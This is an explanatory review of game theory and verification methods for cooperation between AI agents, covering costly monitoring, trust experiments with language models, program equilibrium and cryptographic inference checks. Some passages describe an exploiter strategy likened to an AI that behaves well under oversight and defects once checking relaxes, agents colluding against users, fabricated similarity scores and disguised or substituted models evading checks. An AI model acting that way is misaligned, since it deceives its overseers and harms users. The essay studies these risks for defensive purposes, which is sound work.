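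Harsher penalties don't necessarily reduce careless work. If A's company had to pay a regulator another 4 points, B's agent would check only a quarter of the time, and A's agent would be careless just as often as before. How often A's agent is careless depends on what B's agent pays for a check and what it gains from catching careless work. Halving the cost of a check would halve the rate of careless work.

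In a repeated relationship without fines, the reward for checking has to come from the agents' future behavior. *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2008) assumes that an agent can always pay to see exactly what another agent did, but that nobody else can see whether it paid. A check therefore has no effect on the other agent, and is worth paying for only if the information might change what the checking agent does next.

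Grim trigger therefore fails, because both agents are certain to cooperate in the first week and so neither pays to look. The belief-free rules fail too, because an agent following one could defect forever without looking and lose nothing. Miyagawa and colleagues conclude that an agent must sometimes strictly prefer to cooperate, depending on what the other agent did, and must be unsure what the other agent did.

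### Deliberate defections as a test

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, solve the problem for agents that can make public announcements. They divide the relationship into blocks of K rounds. In each block, each agent secretly picks one round to check the other and two rounds to deliberately depart from the agreed plan. When the block ends, the agents simultaneously announce which rounds they picked, what they did in them and what they saw. If the announcements contradict each other, punishment begins.

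The planned departures can expose a checker that skips its check. Suppose the two companies' agents use blocks of 100 weeks, and B's agent claims without checking that A's agent worked carefully in week 40. There is a 2% chance that week 40 was one of A's two planned careless weeks, in which case the announcements clash. The checks in turn keep A's agent to its plan, since each extra careless week has a 1% chance of being the one that B's agent examines.

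Both risks are small, but a clash ends cooperation for good. If a check subtracts 5 points, the agents average about 2.93, counting the points they lose through planned careless weeks. But they must be very patient, with δ a little above 0.995, which corresponds to a relationship of more than 200 weeks.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman use fixed blocks of rounds because an agent that decided afresh each round whether to check might happen to check many times in a row, and no future payoff could then compensate it for the cost. They also adjust the payoffs of the next block so that no agent cares which rounds it picked for checking. Because of this adjustment, each agent needs two planned departures. With only one, an agent that had already seen another agent's departure could safely claim to have checked in the first round, when the cost counts for most, and collect too much compensation.

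When two agents' reports conflict, the conflict doesn't show which agent lied, so both have to be punished. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection punishes both. In other games, it may be impossible to hold the same two agents to their worst payoffs at once. With three or more agents, Ben-Porath and Kahneman therefore assign new checkers after each conflict, and the same pair never faces punishment twice in a row.

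The result holds however expensive a check is, because more patient agents can use longer blocks, which spread the cost of one check over more rounds. It also holds if the agents have free signals, as long as these are never conclusive. If some crashes proved that A's agent had been careless, B's agent would wait for such a crash and report it instead of paying for a check.

### Checking without announcements

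Miyagawa and colleagues do without announcements. Their agents communicate only through their moves, and a public random draw coordinates them:

1. In a normal week, each agent works carefully but is careless with a small probability. After the work is done, the draw decides whether both agents check or neither does.
2. If they check, the draw picks one agent. If that agent was careless, permanent defection may follow, with a probability that makes an occasional careless week neither profitable nor costly.
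3. Otherwise, one agent has to take an exam the following week. It works carefully if the other agent was careful in the week of the check, and carelessly if not. An agent that skipped the check has to guess.
4. The other agent gets only a noisy free signal of this answer. In a later week it approves or disapproves of the answer through its own move, and approval slightly raises the examined agent's future payoff.

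The exam makes it valuable to know what the other agent did, because an agent's best move now depends on it. Since checks are rare, a small change in the terms of cooperation lasts a long time, so even slight rewards and penalties are enough to make the agents check.

Miyagawa and colleagues use this method to prove a folk theorem for any cost of observation and almost any kind of free signal. *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* shows that agents can approach full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without any free signals if the cost of observation is small.

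These theorems rely on patient agents checking so rarely that the cost per round hardly matters. But Lehrer and Solan (2018), in *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, study very short rounds, where the cost of a check is small in absolute terms but far more than one round is worth. They find that agents can then typically reach only some of the folk theorem's payoffs. This case may be common for software, where an exchange can take milliseconds and an audit of it several minutes.

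Companies seem unlikely to install agents that do careless work on purpose to keep their partners alert. But they could test a checking agent by planting harmless mistakes, much as inspectors test airport security staff by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

### Trust as less checking

A simpler approach is to check a new partner closely and an established one only occasionally. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. The definition applies to both people and software because it depends on how often an agent checks, not on what it thinks.

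In one model, an agent has to pay to learn whether its partner cooperated. A trusting cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat and checking every round. Once the cooperative moves it has seen outnumber the defections by a set margin (three in the main simulations), it cooperates unconditionally and checks only one round in four. If a check then reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game with that partner.

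Perret and colleagues also include a strategy designed to exploit this one. It cooperates until the other agent trusts it, then always defects. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers relax their oversight.

With the payoffs used here, their penalty for checking equals half a point. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat agents average 2.50 points a round and two trusting cooperators average 2.85. The exploiter earns 5 points a round for about four rounds, until a check exposes it, and 1 point a round after that, so it averages only 1.41, while its victim averages 0.58. Over ten rounds, however, the exploiter would average 2.84, slightly more than two trusting cooperators would (2.76). This kind of trust is therefore safe only if the agents are likely to keep interacting long after checking drops.

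Perret and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents in which successful strategies spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting cooperators were the most common type when checks were moderately expensive, but agents that always defected were the most common when checks were very expensive. Adding both trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost they tried.

An agent that never checked would earn more than the trusting cooperators around it, as the checker's problem implies. But unconditional cooperators hardly ever became established in the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because defectors soon exploited them. The occasional arrival of defectors thus keeps checking worthwhile, as the planned departures do in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's blocks.

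Checking less often also makes agents more forgiving. Unlike tit-for-tat, a trusting cooperator misses three out of four accidental defections, so cooperation continues. It misses the same share of deliberate defections, but an accident usually isn't repeated, while a determined defector keeps defecting, so a check soon catches it.

In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when agents made execution errors in 2% to 3% of moves, and they still helped at error rates of up to 10%. Perret and colleagues didn't model perception errors, but agents that check fewer moves have fewer chances to misread one. If each of two agents examines one move in four and misreads 5% of those, the first misreading comes after about 40 rounds on average, compared with ten if they examine every move.

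Checking can also be too rare. When trusting agents checked only one round in 25, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in games with a weaker temptation to defect. Perret and colleagues fixed the rate of checking and the trust threshold in advance, so their results don't show which values would evolve.

### How language models decide whom to check

In June 2026, Chen measured trust between language models in much the same way, by counting how often they paid to check each other. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles into a password. Each agent knew only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it could see which agents had endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

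In each round, an agent could do nothing, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password freed everyone still in the game, while a wrong one killed the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted a password, a randomly chosen agent died. Agents that escaped kept their remaining coins.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth was a program that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody told the models when the program was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that had submitted a password. As a baseline, Chen used copies of each model with no memory of earlier games.

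| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% when the fourth agent was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how often it checked. The evidence for GPT-5.4 Mini is unclear, because Chen describes its smaller drop as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix.

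After a teammate failed once early on, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as it did without memory, but the failure did not change how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, up from 7% at baseline, while the two Claude models kept spreading their checks evenly across the team.

Two failures in a row drew a larger share of later checks than two failures separated by other games. When the fourth agent failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its later checks at that agent. When the failures came in games one and five, the share was 24%, about what an even spread of checks would give. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models carry a short summary of the past from game to game, and that two failures in a row fit more easily into a story about an unreliable teammate.

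The difference is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because three of the nine games in the scattered average took place before the second failure. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the order of the failures affected whom the models checked more than how often.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, did worst under every schedule. It kept between 0.7 and 1.2 coins per game, while GPT-5.1, which did best, kept between 2.6 and 3.8. Nearly all (99%) of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible would not make them safer. But the game kills an agent whenever the team hesitates, so too much checking is bound to look bad, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have done poorly for other reasons.

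The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each schedule of failures. More importantly, all four agents had the same goal. The fourth agent had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so the models only had to judge its reliability, and a perfect record was a good reason to stop checking. Between the two software companies, however, an agent may have a perfect record only because it is being checked. An agent that responded to that record as GPT-5.1 did might invite the strategy that Perret and colleagues designed to exploit trust.

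### When seeing more makes cooperation harder

Even free information can do harm, as the running weekly score did. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) describes a more surprising case in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a public signal. As the signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions, they can reach more payoffs in equilibrium and can eventually come close to full efficiency.

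This need not conflict with Kandori's earlier theorem about more accurate public signals, because that theorem only compares a signal with a noisier version of itself. A signal can become less sensitive to actions in other ways, and agents may also use strategies that the theorem doesn't cover.

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a cartel whose firms agreed in advance which of them would win each contract. When the cartel worried about defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose.

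Suppose a job costs any firm 60 to carry out and the designated winner plans to bid 100. Another firm that knows this can bid just under 100, take the job and earn almost 40. If the winner instead picks a secret bid at random between 90 and 110, the average price stays the same, but a rival has to bid just under 90 to be sure of winning, and earns almost 30. A higher bid would earn the rival less on average, since a bid of 100, for instance, would win only half the time and earn an average of 20. Secrecy therefore reduces the gain from cheating by about a quarter.

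Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, argue that seeing other members' prices, sales and profits can help a firm in a cartel find the most profitable way to cheat. Economists usually assume that this information benefits cartels because it exposes cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky give conditions under which privacy is best for cartels whose members each keep to their own part of the market.

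The two software companies still have reason to check finished work, because reviewing what an agent has done deters carelessness. But an agent that knows what its partner is about to do may learn when carelessness would benefit it most. The companies could therefore open their logs to each other after delivery and keep their current plans private.

The same findings matter to anyone who wants to prevent cooperation, such as a competition authority. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of fixing prices sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have colluded. If cartels can work better with less information, that argument is weak. Miyagawa and colleagues' result weakens it further, since their players sustain cooperation without exchanging messages.

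## Can an agent verify another agent's decision rule instead of its actions?

If B's agent could verify the program that A's agent runs, it could know before the work starts what to expect in week twenty-two. A company can publish its agent's source code, let a trading partner run the agent on test inputs, or have an inspector certify it. The agents then no longer have to rely on a noisy record of past behavior, and could cooperate even if they met only once.

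### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each company submits a program that takes the other company's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither company gains by replacing its own.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both companies submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, its program defects and the other company gets at most 1. This sustains cooperation even in a single encounter, so it doesn't matter how patient the agents are.

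*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Tennenholtz's folk theorem for such games, which allows much the same range of payoffs as the folk theorems for patient agents. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it is fair. For example, A's program could always cooperate while B's cooperates only 60% of the time, with each program defecting if the other company submits a different one. A would average 1.8 and B 3.8, and A would still do worse by switching programs.

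Requiring an exact copy is also fragile. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program makes the match fail. Writing the same rule the other way round, as "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate", also makes it fail. Companies that write their agents independently would almost never produce identical programs.

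In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead of comparing text. Their basic program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps two such programs from waiting for each other endlessly. The theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement.

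Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that Andrew Critch extended this result in 2019 to programs that search only proofs up to a certain length. Differences in spacing between the programs' code no longer matter, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

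### Simulating the other program

An agent can run a program without understanding it. It could simply run the other agent's program and copy the result, but if both agents do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small change:

1. With a small probability h, the program cooperates without looking at the other program.
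2. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent.
3. It then copies the move that the other program made in the simulation.

Suppose both companies submit this program with h = 5%. B's program most likely runs A's, which most likely runs B's again, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of stopping, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and each program further out does the same, so both agents really cooperate.

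To see why A's company can't gain by submitting a less cooperative program, suppose its program defects in an extra 1% of runs. It gains T − R = 2 points each time. But B's program simulates it with probability 1 − h and copies what it sees, so B's program defects in an extra (1 − h)% of encounters, which takes R − S = 3 points from A each time. Defecting doesn't pay if

1 − h ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3,

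so h can be at most 1/3. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, since it too starts by cooperating and then copies. The chance that the simulation continues takes the place of the discount factor.

The program also shares tit-for-tat's weakness. A simulation can give the wrong answer if, for example, B's company runs A's program with a different version of a library. A single wrong answer then passes outward through every later copy. If each simulation has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the results are as follows:

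| Chance of cooperating outright (h) | Average number of simulations | Cooperation with 5% errors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 55% | 2.34 |
| 5% | 19 | 67% | 2.57 |
| 10% | 9 | 76% | 2.71 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 91% | 2.90 |

Simulation errors must therefore be rare compared with h. A larger h makes the program faster and more robust, but if h is too large, agents benefit from defecting.

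The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* raises the common complaint about long run times. Oesterheld replies to Filan that a program could detect that its opponent is similar and work out the result without running the whole chain. He also says that simulating and proof-seeking programs cooperate with each other, so companies don't have to agree on one method. Filan objects that the simulating program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Oesterheld is less troubled by this, because a program that looks naive may be part of a strategy to test how others treat it.

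With three agents, the chain of simulations may never end. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − h, and h is small, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If A's program simulates B's program and it defects, A's program may be unable to determine whether B defected first or was punishing C for an earlier defection.

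Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each program simulates all the others in those earlier rounds and responds to the whole history, so the simulations have to end. This method recovers nearly the full folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without the shared sequence, no program that relies on simulation can do so in every game.

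### When the agent shown is not the agent deployed

A company could publish a cooperative program but deploy a different one. Hardware and cryptography offer ways to prove which program is running, and the proof doesn't have to be perfect for agents to cooperate.

Suppose both companies submit the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, and each agent's check fails to recognize a true copy 5% of the time. The average payoff is then

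3 × 0.9025 + 2.5 × 0.095 + 1 × 0.0025 = 2.95.

A company that deploys a disguised defector gets a payoff of 5 if the disguise works and 1 if it doesn't. It gains by cheating only if the disguise works more than 49% of the time. At the same 5% error rate, two tit-for-tat agents that misread each other's moves average 2.25. Agents that check each other's decision rules do much better because each encounter starts with a new check, so a mistake never sets off a cycle of retaliation.

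The 49% limit applies to each attempt, but errors in checking code are probably less random than errors in reading a test result, so a disguise that works once may well work every week.

Agents also have to verify more than each other's models, because a language-model agent's behavior depends on the software around the model and the agent's instructions as well. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), two such agents are exact copies only if their models, software and instructions all match, along with the numerical precision at which the model runs. An agent that checked only the model could miss a line added to the prompt that tells the other agent to cut corners.

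### Measuring how alike two agents are

Agents can rarely see each other's full decision rules, and it is hard to train a neural network to use another network of the same size as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) therefore gives each agent only one noisy number measuring how different the two agents' decision rules are. Each company chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold.

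The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent. In the main example, the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If both companies set a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. If A's company lowers its threshold to 0.9, each agent's measured difference also rises by 0.1, so A's agent defects 20% of the time and B's agent 10%.

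So B's agent defects half as often as A's. In the paper's game, the temptation payoff is 4 and the other payoffs are the same as here, so A gains 1 point each time its agent defects and loses 3 each time B's does. A therefore doesn't benefit from lowering its threshold, and full cooperation is an equilibrium. With a temptation payoff of 5, A gains 2 points each time its agent defects, and the same measure isn't responsive enough to sustain full cooperation. Both companies then have to set a threshold of 2/3 or lower, so their agents cooperate at most two thirds of the time and average at most 2.56 points.

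The amount of noise doesn't affect these results, because the companies can scale their thresholds to match it, but the shape of the noise does. For bell-shaped noise and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds have to be at or below the most common noise value, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

In theory, a designer can sustain any outcome that full transparency allows by tailoring the measure to that outcome. The 2022 paper also shows that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, more natural measures lead to equal payoffs in the best equilibrium, which avoids lopsided bargains like the 60% example.

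Neural networks didn't find these equilibria without preparatory training. The researchers trained pairs of networks against each other in a complex one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. In all 26 runs without preparatory training, the networks failed to cooperate, and their payoffs averaged −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully right after the preparatory training, but partly unlearned this cooperation when they trained against each other.

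### Similarity scores for language models

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score for how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without the score, all the models except the old GPT-4o almost always defected. With it, six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

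GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten answers.

The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. If that probability is b, each extra defection gains 2 points and loses 3b, so cooperation requires b to be at least 2/3 with the payoffs used here. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the threshold is 1/2. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason that its choice couldn't affect the other player's and that it should therefore defect.

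Decision theorists disagree about which reasoning is right. The threshold agents avoid this dispute because a company that makes its agent less cooperative also changes the measured difference, and the other agent responds to that change. This gives the company a reason to keep its agent cooperative. A score from an unrelated test, such as a personality test, does not, because the company could train its agent to defect in trade without changing its answers to the test.

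The models mostly ignored this problem. They cooperated about as much when the score supposedly came from a personality test as when it came from questions about decision-making. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that a score based on random coin tosses was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when that score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores for pairs of models. They either used a formula to compare the models' answers or had each model judge how similar the other's answers and reasoning were to its own. The table shows the average payoffs when the models then played each other, on a scale where 0% is mutual defection and 100% is mutual cooperation.

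| Source of the score | Formula | Models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Decision-theory problems | 43% | 55% |
| Expert-level exam questions | 2% | 62% |

On the exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that the formula led to almost no cooperation. The models still judged each other to be similar and cooperated. High payoffs here are weak evidence that a score is reliable, because a false score that leads both models to cooperate raises payoffs as much as a true one. Kundu and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

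### Paying to simulate

Simulating another company's agent takes computing time, so an agent that expects cooperation may skip the simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this problem with a trust game in which Alice decides whether to trust Bob's robot with an investment and can pay to simulate the robot first.

Suppose Alice must decide whether to trust a robot that Bob programs. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20 points. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she declines, both get 0. Without simulation, Bob would program the robot to defect, so Alice declines. If Alice can run a simulation that shows what the robot will do but takes 5 points from her payoff, there is an equilibrium in which the robot defects 5% of the time. Alice simulates it 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it without simulating.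 On average, she gets 14 points and Bob gets 20.

As in the inspection game, some defection has to remain. In the 2023 paper's example, the robot defects 7% of the time. With the payoffs above, simulation helps as long as the deduction for using it is less than about 17 points.

Simulating the robot no longer helps if it bases its move on random numbers that Alice can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers this case, in which she can learn only how likely the robot is to defect. She gains by trusting it if that probability is below 1/6, so Bob sets it at almost exactly 1/6. Her expected gain is then about zero, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation, so she declines again.

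The 2024 paper also includes a version in which Alice can partially trust the robot. Suppose a smaller investment gains her 10 if the robot cooperates and loses her 10 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the robot defects at most 10% of the time. If Bob wants her full trust, he has to keep to that limit, which leaves her an average gain of 8.

### Inferring the rule of a learning agent

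An agent that keeps learning has no fixed policy to verify, but a partner can still check whether it is learning in the agreed way. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, describes two companies that agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs. Each company then deploys a learning algorithm that maximizes this measure and punishes departures from it.

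The agreed algorithm divides time into blocks. In a cooperative block, an agent first improves its estimate of the best joint policy and then follows that policy. If the other agent departs from the algorithm at any step, the agent spends the next block learning and using a policy that lowers the other's payoff as punishment. It then returns to cooperation.

Under perfect policy monitoring, each agent can verify at every step whether the other's action is the one the agreed algorithm would choose. Clifton and Riché prove that neither company can then raise its long-run average payoff by deploying a different algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that no mistake permanently affects the environment, an assumption they call unrealistic.

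Their theorem requires error-free monitoring. If an agent wrongly detects a departure in one step out of a thousand, a block of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing a false alarm. Because the construction also needs the blocks to grow longer over time, almost every cooperative block would eventually contain a false alarm, and each agent would punish in about every other block.

Clifton and Riché replace the exact check with a statistical test when policy monitoring is imperfect. The agent estimates the policy the other agent would follow if it were learning cooperatively, and separately finds the policy that best fits the other's actual behavior. It then draws 50 random samples from the last 200 observations and compares how well the two policies fit each sample. It punishes only if the cooperative policy fits worse in at least about 95% of the samples, averaged over the last 20 steps.

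In simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, two agents with this test learned to cooperate. They also punished an agent that learned only to maximize its own reward, although in the coin game this left the punishing agent with very low payoffs. Clifton and Riché don't prove that the tested version is an equilibrium, and that version needed a lot of tuning.

One of the test's failures resembles the crash in week twenty-one. Several routes to a coin can be equally good for both agents, but the test counted it as defection if the other agent took a different route from the predicted one. Clifton and Riché avoided the problem by training the agents to keep their behavior varied. Their agents always saw each other's actions correctly, so the simulations don't show what would happen if they also misread actions.

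### What an agent risks by revealing its rule

Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms don't reveal how their programs work, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Disclosure can also help a partner exploit an agent it otherwise cooperates with. If B's agent treats isolated defections as noise, A's agent could learn this from that agent's code and defect just rarely enough to go unpunished.

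The danger depends on what the agent reveals. If its agent checks deliveries often enough to deter careless work, B's company can safely publish how often it checks, but not the random numbers that determine which deliveries it checks.

An agent can also benefit from revealing its own rule. If B's company publishes a program that copies whatever A's program does, A does best by submitting one that cooperates. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* finds that free simulation gives the simulated player the same advantage as committing first. In other games, simulation helps one player and harms the other, or harms both.

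Companies can limit the risk of revealing their agents' rules through conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its rule only if its partner does the same. A third party could collect both programs and release both or neither. It could also keep them secret and release only a measure of their similarity, which would reveal much less to a competitor. If one company refuses to take part, its partner may suspect that it has something to hide, but it may just as plausibly be protecting trade secrets.

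Customers may not want the agents to recognize each other at all. Kundu and colleagues note that similar agents could collude against users or third parties.

### When a verified agent seems to defect

Two agents that have verified that they both play tit-for-tat will still start retaliating when one misreads a move. To benefit from verification, they need a rule that depends less on the moves they observe. If B's agent has verified that A's agent works carefully on every job, it can ignore the crash in week twenty-one.

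Ignoring every crash would be unwise if A's company might have replaced the program since the last check. Suppose the verified program works carefully, any replacement would always be careless, and B's agent is 99% sure that A's agent still runs the verified program. If signals are wrong 5% of the time, one crash lowers that confidence to 84%, and a second crash in a row lowers it to 22%. So B's agent can reasonably overlook one crash but should verify the program again after the second.

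## What can one AI agent actually verify about another with present technology?

B's agent had good reason to verify A's program again after two crashes in a row. With present technology, it can get strong evidence about which model wrote A's code and fairly good evidence about whether the code works, but much less evidence about how A's agent will behave next week.

### Signed logs and agent identifiers

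An agent signs a record by attaching a cryptographic mark that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends that each company sign a record of its own agent's actions. The companies would then combine these records in a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The framework points out that a signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action happened.

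Suppose A's agent signs the statement "all tests passed with version 2 of the library" when it delivers its code in week twenty-one. B's agent can then see that the two companies use different versions. But A's agent could have signed the statement without running any tests. A signed log gives both agents the same record of what each claimed, which helps them settle disputes, but it doesn't lower the false-alarm rate or raise the detection rate unless somebody checks the claims.

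An identifier links an agent to the company or person responsible for it. Without one, punishment is pointless, because an agent could defect, return the next week under a new name, and earn 5 points every week. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has the authority to issue identifiers to every agent on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. When one person can run many agents, a reputation system that counts endorsements by agent instead of by person is easy to manipulate.

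### Hardware attestation

Some processors can certify which software they are running. When a program loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. B's agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program A's company promised to run. B's agent has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the processor, but it doesn't need to see the program as long as somebody it trusts has inspected one with the same hash.

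An attestation is evidence about agent A's decision rule, and it becomes a public signal if A's company publishes it. Most false alarms come from harmless updates, which also change the hash, so the companies have to agree on a list of approved versions.

An attestation based on a hash covers only what was hashed, so a hash of the model alone would not reveal changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory.

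### Checking that a stated model wrote the text

A's company could save computing time by running a model that needs less computation than the one it promised. B's agent can't detect this by running the promised model itself and comparing the results, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always picked the token (a word or part of a word) it rated most likely.

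The Token-DiFR method allows for these differences. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. If B's company knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can run the promised model over the finished text and work out which token should have been picked at each position. With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens match, and most of the rest are near-ties. A different model produces more mismatches and larger gaps between the totals of the expected and actual tokens.

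Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models and limited false alarms to 1%. It detected a model compressed to 4 bits per number almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and for one model the simplest version of the test missed the smallest changes when honest providers used different hardware. The check adds no work for the provider. The verifier has to run the model too, but reading a finished text is typically three to five times faster than writing one.

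This check raises few false alarms and almost always detects what it tests for, so it is about as good as the better of the two shared test suites, which let the agents average 2.98 points. But it detects only one kind of careless work, and would miss it if A's agent used the promised model but skipped its tests.

In a second method, the provider also sends compressed samples of the model's internal activity. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit compression of the model itself. These samples show that the promised model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A's company could produce the text some other way and run it through the promised model afterward. Because this would save no computing time, the check removes the financial reason to cheat, though other reasons may remain.

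Both methods require the verifier to have a copy of the model, so a company with a secret model would need a third party that both sides trust. According to *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), word-frequency statistics from a few thousand tokens can distinguish models without access to their internals. B's agent could use these statistics to test which family of models A's company uses, but they provide no evidence about the instructions given to A's agent.

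### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let A's company show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing its model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proof certifies an answer only if the proven statement ties together the model, the input and the computation. Anyone can check the proof within milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far longer.

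Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another that takes 803 seconds per pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token requires a separate pass, the second system would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

More recent work is faster, though not directly comparable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving steps of a model's training in 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, depending on the model's size. But training handles all the tokens of a text at once, while a model writes an answer one token at a time. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the network, so many machines can work in parallel.

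If the cryptography is sound, these proofs almost never raise false alarms or miss a substituted model. Patient agents don't need that much certainty every week. At δ = 0.9, a perfect check in one randomly chosen week out of nine was enough to deter careless work. A check that runs every week but catches only one substitution in nine would work just as well, provided it never raises a false alarm.

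*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this. In its method, A's company first commits to all the values its model computed, so that it can't change them later. B's agent picks a random value in the last layer and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

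If A's company used a very different model, the chain should break somewhere, and in experiments with such models the test detected the swap every time. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But A's company has to reveal some of its model's internal values, and the method protects less against cheating that goes beyond simply swapping models.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle disputes between two servers that report different results for the same computation. As long as one server is honest, a referee can find the step where the two computations diverge by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, and then check only that step. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. Both sides get the same verdict, and its accuracy is far higher than the 75% to 80% that Boyd and Mathew's arbitrator needed.

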